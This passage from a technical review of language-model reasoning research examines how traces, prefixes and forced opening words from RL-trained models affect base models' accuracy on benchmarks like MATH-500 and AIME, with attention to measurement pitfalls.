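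A second figure in the paper is hard to reconcile with the first. One reader, Falcon3-10B, agreed with the writers on about 97% of the 1,319 questions, so it disagreed on about 40. Yet on 688 questions that it got wrong on its own and all four writers got right, it reached the correct answer with their traces only 48.9% of the time. That leaves about 350 disagreements, or 27% of the benchmark. By the paper's definitions, the reader received the question and the trace in both tests. The tests must still have differed somehow, and traces that stated the answer in only one of them would explain the gap.

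The same researchers asked each writer to put a serious error into its own trace and leave out the final answer. On GSM8K, these traces made readers abandon 49.2% of the answers they had got right alone. The readers had no stated answer to copy, so many of them seem to have followed the faulty reasoning. Some may only have been confused by incoherent traces. Annotators checked 1,000 corrupted traces and agreed unanimously on 925, about a quarter of which were incoherent.

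A more direct test for copying would change only the stated answer. If a trace correctly derives 117 but every statement of the result is changed to 118, a reader that answers 118 has copied, and one that answers 117 has used the derivation. Running this test on both readers would give an estimate of k for each.

### Reinforcement learning and agreement among readers

If reinforcement learning makes a model's traces more useful, outside readers should benefit from them too. Pal and colleagues trained two models on MedCalc-Bench with GRPO, the algorithm used for the Qwen3-4B pair. They gave traces from before and after training to the same five reasoning models, so any change in the readers' scores is a writer effect.

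| Writer | Writer's own accuracy | Readers' average accuracy | Agreement among readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before GRPO | 0.11 ± 0.03 | 0.30 ± 0.052 | 0.11 ± 0.007 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, after GRPO | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.29 ± 0.044 | 0.39 ± 0.061 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before GRPO | 0.12 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.050 | 0.25 ± 0.019 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, after GRPO | 0.45 ± 0.05 | 0.44 ± 0.039 | 0.46 ± 0.035 |

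The paper labels the untrained versions "Base", but the DeepSeek model is distilled and the Llama model has had instruction training, so neither is a base model in the sense used here.

Training raised agreement among readers for both writers, but it raised the readers' accuracy only with the Llama traces. After training, readers of the DeepSeek traces agreed with one another 39% of the time but were right only 29% of the time. Two readers cannot both be right more often than they are right on average, so they must have agreed on a wrong answer at least 10% of the time.

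This case is weak evidence about whether a real gain would transfer, because the DeepSeek model hardly improved. Its own accuracy rose by 7 points, with a standard error of about 5 if the two scores are independent. Readers given its traces from before or after training did no better than the 29% they averaged with an empty trace.

The Llama model is the better test. Its own accuracy rose by 33 points and its readers' accuracy by 19, so other models could evidently use much of what it learned. But it was trained on the same kind of medical calculation, so the new traces may have helped simply by containing the right formulas. The 19 points are also not a recovery rate, because none of the readers was the untrained Llama model.

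Agreement can also mislead because models that read the same unfinished text can make the same wrong guess. On AIME, Cheng and colleagues looked for the earliest prefix after which all four readers gave the same answer. In forced-answer mode, accepting that answer would have given accuracy 11.9 points below the writer's. Waiting until the readers agreed on it for two prefixes in a row removed this gap. Agreement scores should therefore be reported with accuracy.

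### The missing base reader

A limited search found no published experiment that gives an RL-trained model's complete trace to its own base model and forces an answer. All the readers used by Cheng and colleagues and by Pal and colleagues had been trained for reasoning. Such models normally produce a closed reasoning section followed by an answer, and they may be better than a base model at finding the conclusion in a long trace, so their near-perfect scores may not carry over to base models.

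In the study by Aggarwal and colleagues, the models that read the traces had no special training for reasoning. One pair comes fairly close to the missing case, a base model reading traces from a version of itself trained with reinforcement learning. In that pair, Phi-4 reads traces from Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft made by fine-tuning Phi-4 on another model's solutions. But Phi-4 already had instruction training, and the fine-tuning was imitation, not reinforcement learning.

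In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to three small base models, using GSM8K, which makes them suitable writers for this comparison. Other, instruction-trained models then had to guess the writer's answer from up to 90% of its trace, without seeing the question, so that they could not solve it themselves. Hiding the question is a useful control for agreement, but it also removes information an ordinary reader would use to make sense of the trace.

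For the Llama and Gemma writers, the guessers did worse with traces from models trained by reinforcement learning than with traces from the same base models after supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller argue that rewarding only the answer lets a model's wording drift from ordinary language when the task is new to it. In their printed example, a Llama model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

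If larger models drift in this way, a base reader might fail on a trace because of its wording, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the trace contained nothing useful. An RL-trained reader may not do better either. Llama and Gemma models from separate reinforcement learning runs were worse at following one another's traces than models from separate fine-tuning runs were. The evidence comes from one dataset and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

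*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the right kind of reader for this test, a base model given the RL-trained model's trace. It feeds in the trace one token at a time and records whether the base model would have chosen the same next token. It also measures perplexity, which is lower when the base model assigns the text a higher probability. Neither measurement shows what the base model would answer at the end. A model can assign high probability to nearly every word of a solution and still get the final number wrong, or assign low probability to many of the words and still copy the number correctly.

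## Giving the reader part of a trace and letting it continue

A reader that must answer immediately from a complete trace can often copy the answer. If it gets only the first part of the trace and can continue reasoning, it has to finish the solution itself, and its accuracy depends on how good a starting point the prefix is. Repeating the test with increasingly long prefixes shows where the useful text is in the trace.

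### The procedure

The writer solves each problem once, and the experimenter cuts the saved trace at several points, for example after every tenth of its length or after 20, 128 and 1,000 tokens. The experimenter puts each prefix after the problem, where the reader's own reasoning would begin, and adds no end marker or answer cue. The reader then continues from the last token as if it had written the prefix itself. The experimenter samples many continuations from each prefix, checks their final answers and plots accuracy against prefix length.

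A base reader's curve starts at its ordinary score, because with no prefix the reader solves the problem on its own. The curve ends at A(RL,base), the base model's score when given the RL-trained model's complete trace. The experimenter can calculate a recovery rate at every point in between.

Cutting by fraction and cutting by token count give very different prefixes. For the RL-trained Qwen3-4B model, the first 20 tokens are roughly one sentence and make up 0.3% of an average trace. The first 20% is about 1,300 tokens, which can hold most of the solution to an easy problem. Cutting by fraction also gives the reader more text when the writer's trace is longer, even if the extra length comes from checking an answer the writer had already found.

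The experimenter should cut the saved sequence of tokens rather than the text, because a tokenizer may split a broken-off word differently. The token limit should also include the prefix, or the curve may rise only because longer prefixes increase the total number of tokens allowed.

### The potential of a prefix

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, call the chance of success from a given point the potential of the prefix. For a problem x and a prefix c,

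pot(c) = P(final answer is correct | x, c),

where the reader writes everything after c. They estimate it by sampling 128 continuations and counting the correct ones. If the true potential is 50%, this estimate has a standard error of 4.4 points, so a dip of five points between neighbouring prefixes of one trace may be noise. Ten cuts in one trace for each of 120 AIME problems would take 153,600 continuations at this rate. A curve averaged over all the problems needs far fewer per prefix, because most of its error comes from the choice of problems.

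The definition also explains what a rise in the curve means. At any point, the reader's potential is already an average over all the ways in which it might continue. If d is the next stretch of text, then

pot(c) = E[ pot(c, d) ] when the reader writes d.

If the prefixes come from the reader's own traces, the average curve is therefore flat. If another model writes d, the average change in potential is

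E[ pot(c, d) ] when the writer writes d − E[ pot(c, d) ] when the reader writes d.

The curve rises where the writer's text is better than what the reader would have written from the same point. It stays flat where the two are equally good, even if that stretch contains an essential calculation. In an example from Bachmann and colleagues, supplying a long multiplication that the model can do reliably does not change the potential, even though the model would otherwise have had to do it.

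A model's own curve is flat only if the experimenter keeps all its traces, right and wrong. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, the average potential of all its traces is 10% at every cut. The average over its correct traces alone starts at 10% and ends at 100%, because the experimenter has discarded the failures. Bachmann and colleagues prove that this average never falls from one token to the next. An experimenter who transplants only the RL-trained model's correct traces will therefore probably see a rise that comes partly from this selection. A fair comparison uses the base model's own correct traces, or unfiltered traces from both models.

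Individual traces are much less orderly than the average. For correct responses to AIME 2024 problems, Bachmann and colleagues found that only 15% to 45% of the curves rose steadily, depending on the model. In one trace for a problem about a box, Qwen2.5-7B applied the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which gives too weak a bound for that problem, and its chance of success dropped sharply. That chance recovered when the model identified a symmetry and then found the root of a cubic equation. It jumped again at a simple arithmetic step that the model often got wrong.

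In another trace, Qwen3-0.6B wrote at length without getting closer to a solution, then guessed 80 and was right. The potential stayed flat until the guess. A prefix from such a trace would be useless to a reader, although the checker counts the whole trace as correct. One cut per trace is not enough, because a base model that does badly from the 40% mark may have received a prefix that ends in a detour the writer later abandoned.

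### The first twenty tokens

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* comes close to testing a base model on prefixes from its RL-trained version. The prefixes come from the base model with only the leading component of the weight change from reinforcement learning added, which scores almost as well as the model with the full change. The researchers kept the first n tokens of this model's traces and let the base model continue. They report that with 20 tokens, the base model approached the performance of the fully updated model. They conclude that the gain arises mainly at the start of the trace, where the model represents the problem and settles on a strategy.

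Their written account of this result does not name the model or benchmark. It also gives no accuracies or recovery rate, so "approached" could mean 80% or 98% of the gain.

If the result is as strong as it sounds, then once the base model has the first 20 tokens, the rest of the writer's text can be only slightly better, on average, than what the base model would write itself. The paper's explanation that these tokens supply a strategy is less convincing. The paper prints answers to a question about the area of a triangle, and both trained versions open with "Alright" and a remark about having a geometry problem in front of them. After about 20 tokens, they are still restating the question and have given no strategy for the base model to take over.

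The base model's own answer to the same question also opens by restating it, but in the tone of a textbook solution. So the borrowed sentence may work by changing the style of what follows. One-word prefixes test this more directly. The sentence may also help the base model answer despite a confusing prompt template. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter would need at least the base model's score when it continues from 20 tokens of its own, under the same sampling settings.

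The researchers also list the words in the RL-trained model's traces that would not have been the base model's most probable choice. Some are openings, such as "Alright" and "Let", but others, such as "But" and "Wait", mark a later change of direction. If 20 tokens are enough, the base model must either make these later changes by itself once it has started in the right way, or manage without them. Counting words like "But" and "Wait" in its continuations would help show which it does.

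A second missing test is the reverse, in which the RL-trained model continues the base model's first 20 tokens. If it still came close to its usual score, the good opening would be sufficient for the gain but not necessary, and it would be just as reasonable to say that the gain arises later.

### Prefixes from a self-trained model

In *A Model Can Help Itself*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the test in both directions, but with a different kind of training. The model writes one response to each question, usually at a lowered temperature at first, and then trains on all its responses, right or wrong. The updated model writes the next batch. This training uses no checker or reward, so the results are not direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

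The training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from about 30% to 65% at temperature 1. Lowering the initial model's temperature to 0.3 raised its accuracy to about 50% without any training. Comparing the models only at temperature 1 would therefore hide that a lower temperature can achieve much of the same gain.

For the prefix test, the initial and trained models each wrote up to 128 tokens on 128 MATH-500 questions. The researchers cut each prefix before the first recognizable final-answer marker and required at least 32 tokens to remain, which left 120 questions. They did not select prefixes by correctness. Each reader continued every prefix four times, with a limit of 3,072 tokens that included the prefix. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

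| Writer of the prefix (temperature 1) | Initial model continues at temperature 1 | Trained model continues at temperature 1 | Initial model continues at temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 34.2 | 41.5 | 39.8 |
| Trained model | 58.1 | 70.2 | 72.5 |

The first two columns cover all four combinations of writer and reader. Changing both from the initial model to the trained model raises the score by 36.0 points. Changing only the writer adds 24.0 points when the initial model is the reader and 28.8 when the trained model is. Changing only the reader adds 7.3 points on the initial model's prefixes and 12.1 on the trained model's. The first 128 tokens therefore account for 66% of the gain if the text changes first and 80% if the weights change first. The interaction between writer and reader is 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to 10.8, so it may be zero.

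These results support the idea that early text matters. The trained model scored only 41.5% when it continued the initial model's prefixes, so it could not make up for a poor start. But a 128-token prefix is more than six times as long as a 20-token one, and the initial model at temperature 1 still fell 12 points short when it continued the trained model's prefixes.

Lowering the initial model's sampling temperature to 0.3 closed that gap. It then scored 72.5% when continuing the trained model's prefixes, compared with 70.2% for the trained model. On the initial model's own prefixes, it scored 1.7 points below the trained model. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The trained model's advantage as a reader may therefore come almost entirely from writing less randomly.

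### A cooler writer as the control

The writer's advantage could have the same cause, so Li and colleagues had the initial model write a second set of prefixes at temperature 0.3. The same cutting rules left 107 questions with a usable prefix from every writer. In this comparison, the reader is always the initial model at temperature 0.3, and only the text it receives changes.

| Text given to the initial model | Accuracy |
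|---|---|
| No prefix | 57.83% |
| Its own prefix, written at temperature 0.3 | 55.37% |
| A generic opening of 19 tokens | 55.37% |
| The trained model's prefix, cut to the length of its own | 68.46% |
| The trained model's prefix, full length | 69.16% |

The trained model's full prefixes beat the initial model's by 13.79 points. When lengths were matched, the advantage was 13.08 points (95% interval 5.4 to 21.0). The trained model's length-matched prefixes also beat no prefix by 10.63 points, so the advantage is not just due to harm from the initial model's prefixes. The generic opening did not help, so it is less likely that any text that gets the model past its prompt would help.

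Of this 13.79-point advantage, 12.38 points come from the 19 questions, out of 107, on which the initial model's prefix was shorter than 128 tokens. On those questions, the reader scored 86.84% from the trained model's prefixes and 17.11% from its own. On the other 88, both writers filled the 128 tokens, and the scores were 65.34% and 63.64%. The measured difference there is 1.70 points, and the true difference could easily be zero.

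In 18 of the 19 cases, the prefix was short because the cooled initial model had already reached an answer marker. The researchers cut the text just before the marker, so the reader resumed where the text was about to state an answer, usually a wrong one. Matching the lengths does not remove this difference, because after the same number of tokens the trained model was normally still working on the solution. Only these 19 prefixes needed shortening, so about 11.7 of the 13.08 length-matched points come from the same questions.

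The trained model's openings help, but mainly because they don give an answer too early. On most questions, the initial model wrote an equally useful opening once the researchers lowered its temperature. The researchers split the questions into these two groups after seeing the data, and the groups contain different questions, so the comparison only suggests the cause. The test may also understate the effect of premature answers, because the 13 questions that dropped out when the researchers added the lower-temperature openings had fewer than 32 tokens left after the cut.

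Answer leakage seems to have had little effect on the comparison at temperature 1. In 14 of the 120 pairs, at least one prefix contained the correct answer as a literal string, though some of these matches may have been unrelated numbers. On the remaining 106 pairs, the writer effect with the initial model as reader was still 24.1 points. This check would miss an answer written in another form or a nearly finished calculation.

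Li and colleagues also trained the same model with GRPO, which did better than self-training on their benchmarks, but they ran the prefix test only on the self-trained model. Reinforcement learning can reward a way of starting that the initial model rarely uses, while self-training begins by strengthening what the model already prefers. A base model sampled at a lower temperature may therefore be a weaker substitute for an RL-trained writer than it was for the self-trained one. This control is still essential, because without it the 24-point writer effect would have looked like evidence of better planning on all kinds of questions.

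### Stronger writers and weaker readers

Other prefix studies use pairs of models that differ in size or family. Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B partial traces from Qwen3-32B and from GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025. As little as 20% of a trace clearly improved the small model's accuracy, including on problems it had not solved before. Traces from Qwen3-32B helped more than those from GPT-OSS-20B, perhaps because their style was closer to the small model's own.

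In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B continued text by Qwen3-235B on AIME 2024, and again 20% was enough to help. This text was the tidy solution that Qwen3-235B wrote after finishing its reasoning, not the trace itself. The model had already tried and rejected other approaches by then, so even the first lines of the solution benefit from work on the whole problem. Twenty percent of such a solution may contain much more information than 20% of a trace, so the percentages in the two experiments shouldn't be compared directly.

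In the provider–receiver study by Cheng and colleagues, when readers were forced to answer AIME problems, their first correct answer usually came only after the trace had stated it. When they could continue reasoning, it usually came earlier, so they could not simply have copied it from the trace. Free continuation therefore largely removes the copying problem that made forced answers hard to interpret.

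But when the reader can continue freely, its own ability again affects the result. If it can solve a problem alone, it will tend to get the answer right from the first prefix, so early successes on such problems give no information about the trace.

Looking for the first correct answer among ten prefixes also gives the reader ten chances to be right. If it has a 20% chance of solving the problem at each prefix, the prefixes add nothing, and the attempts are independent, it will be right at least once in 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of cases, usually before the answer appears in the trace. The experimenter can correct for this by letting the reader attempt the problem ten times with no prefix and recording its first correct answer in the same way. Plotting the potential avoids this problem because it uses the success rate at each cut rather than the first success.

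### What makes a curve rise

Suppose an RL-trained model's prefixes raise the base model's accuracy more than prefixes sampled from the base model at a lower temperature, and none of them reveals the answer. The prefix may contain a better plan, do work that the base model would otherwise have to do, or leave an easier problem. A curve of accuracy against prefix length looks the same in all three cases.

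An example that Bachmann and colleagues take from AIME 1989 shows how closely they are connected. The problem asks for the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. The useful insight is the identity

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)².

With n = 28, the answer is 28² + 3 × 28 + 1 = 869. A prefix that ends with the identity gives the reader both the approach and the finished algebra, leaving only simple arithmetic.

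To test whether a prefix helps because it contains a better plan, the experimenter can replace it with a short description of the approach that leaves out any results. In this example, the description would be "write the expression as a perfect square." The experimenter must do the same with the base model's prefixes. If the RL-trained model's plan helps and the base model's does not, choosing the approach was part of the difficulty. Another language model can write the descriptions, but it must not see the correct answer or improve on a poor plan.

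The control for completed work instead gives the reader the intermediate results without the reasoning that led to them. In the example, the reader would receive the identity as a bare fact. If this works as well as the full prefix, the reader needed the results but not the reasoning. If accuracy stays high when the reader gets the plan without the results, it could have done the work itself.

An experimenter can test whether the prefix helps only by leaving an easier problem by posing the remaining problem as a new question, such as the value of 28² + 3 × 28 + 1. If the base model answers this as reliably as it does when continuing the prefix, the prefix's wording gives it no further help. On a long problem, the remaining part may be hard to state separately because it depends on definitions and results from earlier in the trace.

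The reader's accuracy can rise as it receives more of the trace, even if the trace gives it no plan it lacked, because each correct step supplied is one fewer it can get wrong. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. Its chance of completing all ten is 10.7%. That chance rises to 16.8% when two correct steps are supplied, and to 32.8% with five.

The right comparison for this case is a prefix from one of the base model's own successful attempts, cut at the same stage of the solution. If it raises accuracy as much as the RL-trained model's prefix does, the gain comes from having a correct partial solution, whichever model wrote it. This control is most difficult to run on the hardest problems, where the base model may have no successful attempts.

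## Forcing only the opening words

The shortest useful transplant is a word or two that the experimenter places at the start of every response, leaving the base model to write the rest. A word such as "Alright" is the same for every problem, so it can't contain a plan, an intermediate result or the answer. If accuracy rises anyway, the word must have changed how the base model writes, and the model must already have been able to write that way.

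A base model's accuracy on a problem is an average over the ways it might begin:

A(base) = Σ p(c | x) × a(c),

where p(c | x) is the probability of opening c and a(c) is the accuracy of responses that begin with it. Forcing one opening replaces the average with a single a(c). Reinforcement learning could therefore raise accuracy without improving any a(c), simply by making good openings more common.

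Comparing openings that the model chose itself would not show whether the opening affects accuracy, because the model may begin differently on easy problems. In tests by Wang and colleagues, half of the correct MATH-500 answers from Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, began with a full stop and a paragraph break, compared with 14% of the wrong ones. Forcing the same opening on every problem keeps the opening from varying with difficulty.

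### "Alright" on the Qwen3-4B pair

The RL-trained Qwen3-4B model usually begins "Alright, I have this problem". The base model often starts calculating immediately or continues the chat template. Zhang and colleagues compared the first 300 characters of 16 responses to each AIME problem. The base model wrote 15.6 distinct openings on average and the RL-trained model only 3.2. The number of distinct final answers differed much less, at 9.42 for the base model and 7.98 for the RL-trained model, so responses with similar openings still often reach different answers.

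They then forced the base model to begin with the first part of this opening and let it continue on its own. In this table, pass@16 is the share of the 120 problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Condition | pass@1 | pass@16 | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% | 0% |
| Base model, "Alright" forced | 13.23% | 35.00% | 35% |
| Base model, "Alright, I" forced | 11.61% | 35.00% | 17% |
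| RL-trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% | 100% |

Forcing the single word "Alright" recovers about a third of the gain, and forcing more of the same opening seems to halve the effect. This difference may be noise, because the two conditions differ by only 31 correct responses out of 1,920 (1.6 points), and the base model's score varies by about two points between runs. If both openings have the same true effect, the best estimate is their average, a recovery rate of 26%. The difference could also be real if the base model does better when it follows "Alright" with something other than ", I".

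The word may also help partly because it stops the base model from opening with the template label "Assistant". Forcing an ordinary word that the RL-trained model doesn't favour would show how much of the 3.2 points comes from this effect, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test. Most of the gain comes only when the base model also borrows the RL-trained model's later word choices, which raises the score to 18.44%.

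### Searching for a cue without an answer key

Zhang and colleagues copied their opening from the RL-trained model. Wang and colleagues looked for openings using only the base model, and call the ones that work token cues. Their search takes 30 training problems and keeps the 20 most probable openings of one or two tokens. The model then writes 16 continuations of each opening for each problem, and the search chooses the opening whose final answers agree most. It measures agreement by the entropy of the answers,

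H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of the 16 responses that give answer a. If all 16 agree, H is zero. For Olmo-3-7B the winner was a full stop, a paragraph break and "Okay", which lowered the average entropy from 1.46 bits to 0.44.

Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake. As a check, the researchers scored 500 two-token openings on MATH-500. The chosen cue ranked eighth, 1.1 points behind the best, and most of the openings ahead of it were variants of "Alright".

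The experiment used one cue for each combination of model and prompt and compared the results with those of models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table shows pass@1 in percent, and the recovery rates are calculated from those scores. The AIME rows average the 2024 and 2025 results.

| Base model | Benchmark | No cue | Cue forced | RL-trained, no cue | Recovery rate |
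|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 109% |
| Olmo-3-7B | AIME | 11.9 | 23.0 | 32.6 | 54% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME | 8.9 | 25.7 | 24.3 | 109% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 54.9 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 81% |
| SmolLM3-3B | MATH-500 | 19.3 | 50.6 | 62.7 | 72% |

For Qwen3-14B, the cue of "Alright" and a comma recovered essentially the whole gain on both benchmarks. For Olmo-3-7B, the cue did so only on the easier benchmark.

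Forcing the same cue on the RL-trained models measures the gap that remains when both models start with the same words. On AIME, the RL-trained Olmo model scores 31.6% with the cue, 8.6 points above the base model with the same cue. For Qwen3-14B, the difference is under one point. So the Olmo model learned something useful on hard problems beyond how to begin, but there is little sign of this for Qwen3-14B. These differences are rough because AIME has only 60 problems over the two years.

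Results from training runs that started from a forced cue agree with the Qwen3-14B result. On MATH-500, the cue alone matched about 100 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning for Olmo-3-7B and about 50 for Qwen3-14B. Training further with the cue in place added little, and ordinary training caught up. Both runs used the MATH training problems, which are easier than AIME, so training on them may have rewarded little beyond what the cue already produces.

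The cue's literal meaning seems to matter very little. The researchers also used GEPA, an automatic prompt optimizer with access to correct answers, to search for a good opening. For Olmo-3-7B it produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully." This is sensible advice, but it raised MATH-500 accuracy to only 67.0%, compared with 77.9% for the cue. On AIME 2024 it scored 9.3%, no better than the 12.0% with no opening.

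### How a word becomes a cue

Wang and colleagues trace the effect to the base models' training data. Olmo's developers released its mid-training data, the selected text used in a late stage of pretraining. It includes synthetic reasoning traces, 83% of which begin with "Okay". The base model was therefore trained on many long, self-checking solutions that follow this word, and it continues the word in the same way.

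In one example, Olmo-3-7B had to work out how many students a school has if 834 of them, two-thirds of the school, take music. When its response began with "Answer", it gave 1002 in five tokens. When its response began with "Okay", it worked through the fraction in 335 tokens and reached the correct answer, 1251. Phrases used to check earlier work appeared in 97% of its responses that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To".

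To test whether the correlation was causal, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training set of 10 billion tokens and repeated that stage of training. With "Chicken" forced at the start, the model trained on the original data scored 2.4% on MATH-500 and in one case invented a problem about chicken nuggets. Training on the edited data turned this arbitrary word into a reasoning cue. The resulting model scored 37.2% with "Chicken", about the same as it scored with "Okay" (38.3%).

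"Okay" still worked after the edit, perhaps because it had already improved accuracy before mid-training. But its probability after the paragraph break fell from 0.15 to about 5 × 10⁻⁷. A base model can therefore have an effective cue that it would almost never write by itself, and ordinary sampling would not reveal it.

The data doesn't fully predict which cue is best. The reasoning traces for SmolLM3-3B also begin with "Okay", but the best cue found for that model was a paragraph break and "The". It scored 51% on MATH-500, compared with 47% for a paragraph break and "Okay".

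The position of the forced word also matters. Olmo scored 69–71% on MATH-500 when "Okay" began its first or second paragraph, but only 23–30% when the word began a paragraph from the third to the sixth, below the 38% it scored with no cue. By those later paragraphs, the model has already begun another kind of solution, and the word interrupts it. Forcing "Wait" by fixed rules later in a response also lowers accuracy.

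### Reinforcement learning and the first word

If the base model can already produce good openings, reinforcement learning can use them by raising their probability. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, the probability of the Olmo cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65 and that of the Qwen3-14B cue from 0.04 to 0.58. Given the same text, the base and RL-trained models differed most in their next-token probabilities at the first two tokens. The Olmo base model also matched the RL-trained model's accuracy when it continued that model's openings.

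Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, found the same concentration in two more base models. They compared next-token probabilities before and after training on mathematics, using text written by the base model. On AIME, the difference at the first token was 19.0 times the average in the body of the response for Qwen3-8B-Base and 9.8 times for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The trained Qwen3-8B model's most likely first word typically ranked sixth in the base model, with an average probability of 4.5%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the trained model's most likely first word already ranked first in the base model, at 39.4%, so forcing it would change fewer responses.

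Their forced-opening test concerns a different kind of training, in which they rewarded the same base models for obeying explicit constraints, such as using no exclamation marks. "Answer" became the most likely first word on AIME problems. Before this training, it ranked about 14th for one base model (average probability 1.9%) and 18th for the other (0.4%). Meanwhile, in a fixed set of mathematics problems, the share on which every attempt failed rose from 20.3% to 64.1%.

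Forcing both trained models to begin with the base model's usual first word, or with a step-by-step opening, increased the share of AIME and sampled MATH-500 problems they solved at least once in 32 attempts. A better opening therefore recovered at least part of the lost performance. Forcing the base models to begin with an answer reduced success for Qwen3-8B-Base but had a neutral or positive effect for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

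This is good evidence that an opening can change how often a model finds a solution, but it gives no recovery rate for training on mathematics, because Wei and colleagues did not force the mathematics-trained models' openings on the base models. Each kind of training also had only one run per model.

### The prompt is a cue too

A base model reads the prompt and the opening as one continuous text, so the end of the prompt can influence the response in the same way as a forced word. One prompt used by Wang and colleagues ends with an instruction to put the answer on its own line after "Answer:", but the instruction has no full stop. Olmo-3-7B often continues the instruction instead of solving the problem. Its first word is "and" with a probability of 0.145, and "but" and "without" are also likely first words. The cue for that prompt therefore starts with a full stop, to end the sentence.

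Ending the sentence is not enough by itself. A full stop, a paragraph break and a random token gave 33–47% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 42% with no cue. The second prompt asks for a boxed answer and ends with "Solution:", which leaves no sentence to finish, but adding a paragraph break and "Okay" still raised accuracy from 35.2% to 73.6%.

Reinforcement learning may teach a model to produce a good opening with only one prompt. The RL-trained Olmo-3-7B model scored 75.0% with its training prompt, which ends in "Answer:", and forcing the cue added just 0.3 points. With the boxed prompt, it scored 52.8%, and forcing the cue raised that to 77.5%. Testing with the boxed prompt alone would therefore greatly underestimate what the model learned from training.

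The opposite error is to give the base model a bad prompt and exaggerate the gain. Qwen3-14B's MATH-500 scores show how large both errors can be:

| Model | Boxed prompt | "Answer:" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.2% | 55.3% |
| RL-trained model | 86.8% | 58.3% |

Reinforcement learning appears to add 14.6 points with the first prompt and 3.0 with the second. Comparing the base model on the second prompt with the RL-trained model on the first would show a gain of 31.5 points, more than half of it due to the difference in prompts. A forced opening would then recover a large share of this inflated gain.

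Even text placed before the question can have such an effect. In *How You Begin is How You Reason*, short descriptions of a reasoning strategy improved the results of an untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B when the model had a small or moderate number of attempts. The descriptions helped more when placed before the problem than after it, and replacing them with number labels rarely worked as well.

Prompts probably also explain much of the contrast between the 35% that Zhang and colleagues recovered and the near-complete recoveries reported by Wang and colleagues. A harder benchmark is only part of the answer, because Qwen3-14B recovered its whole gain on AIME. Both studies tested Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, which allows a rough comparison:

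| Study | Base model, no forced opening | Base model with cue | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 54.9% | 71.5% | 75.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 71.1% | not tested | 84.4% |

The base model scores about as well with Zhang and colleagues' prompt alone as it does with a cue in the other study. Their prompt uses the Qwen3 chat format and ends with a marker that opens the reasoning section, which may already have much of the effect of a cue, so that adding "Alright" helps less. Their RL-trained model is also stronger, which leaves a larger gap for an opening to close. The studies also differ in their token limits and training problems, so the match between 71.1% and 71.5% could be a coincidence. Testing "Alright" under both prompts, with the same RL-trained model as the reference, would show whether the prompt reduces the gain from "Alright".

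The two studies also forced different words. For Qwen3-4B-Base with the boxed prompt, the search by Wang and colleagues selected "To determine", not "Alright". Cues don't transfer reliably even between sizes of one model family, and the researchers found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B among the openings they tried. A cue chosen on mathematics can also lower scores on other tasks. "Alright" followed by a comma lowered Qwen3-14B's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 86.3% to 82.6%. If one forced word fails, another opening that the experimenter hasn't tried may still work for the base model.

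## Swapping single tokens while the text is being written

A forced opening fixes only the first word or two, and the base model writes everything after that. To find out what later words contribute, an experimenter can use cross-sampling, which runs both models side by side and lets the RL-trained model choose occasional tokens throughout the response while the base model writes the rest. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) had already used a similar method to make base models follow instructions. A small instruction-trained model supplied about 10% of the tokens, at points where the base model's certainty fell below a threshold.

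### The cross-sampling algorithm

*Sparse but Critical* describes the procedure for a primary model, which writes by default, and an intervening model, which sometimes takes over:

1. Both models read the problem and the text so far, and each produces its probabilities for the next token.
2. The software computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities.
3. If the divergence is above a fixed threshold, the software draws the next token from the intervening model's probabilities. Otherwise it draws from the primary model's.
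4. The chosen token becomes part of the text for both models, and the process repeats until the response ends or reaches the token limit.

For two sets of probabilities p and q, the divergence is

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m),

where m is the average of p and q, and KL(p, m) = Σ p(v) log[p(v)/m(v)], summed over the tokens v. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.69, when they have no possible token in common. Suppose the base model gives "So" 75% and "Wait" 25%, while the RL-trained model gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is then 0.16. The thresholds in the main experiments ranged from 0.03 to 0.1.

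Before computing the divergence, the researchers keep only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach 70%, because their sampling also discards the rest. In the example, this leaves the base model with only "So" and the RL-trained model with only "Wait", so the divergence rises from 0.16 to 0.69. Where both models give the same token more than 70% probability, the divergence becomes zero. The researchers report that their overall findings stay the same without this step.

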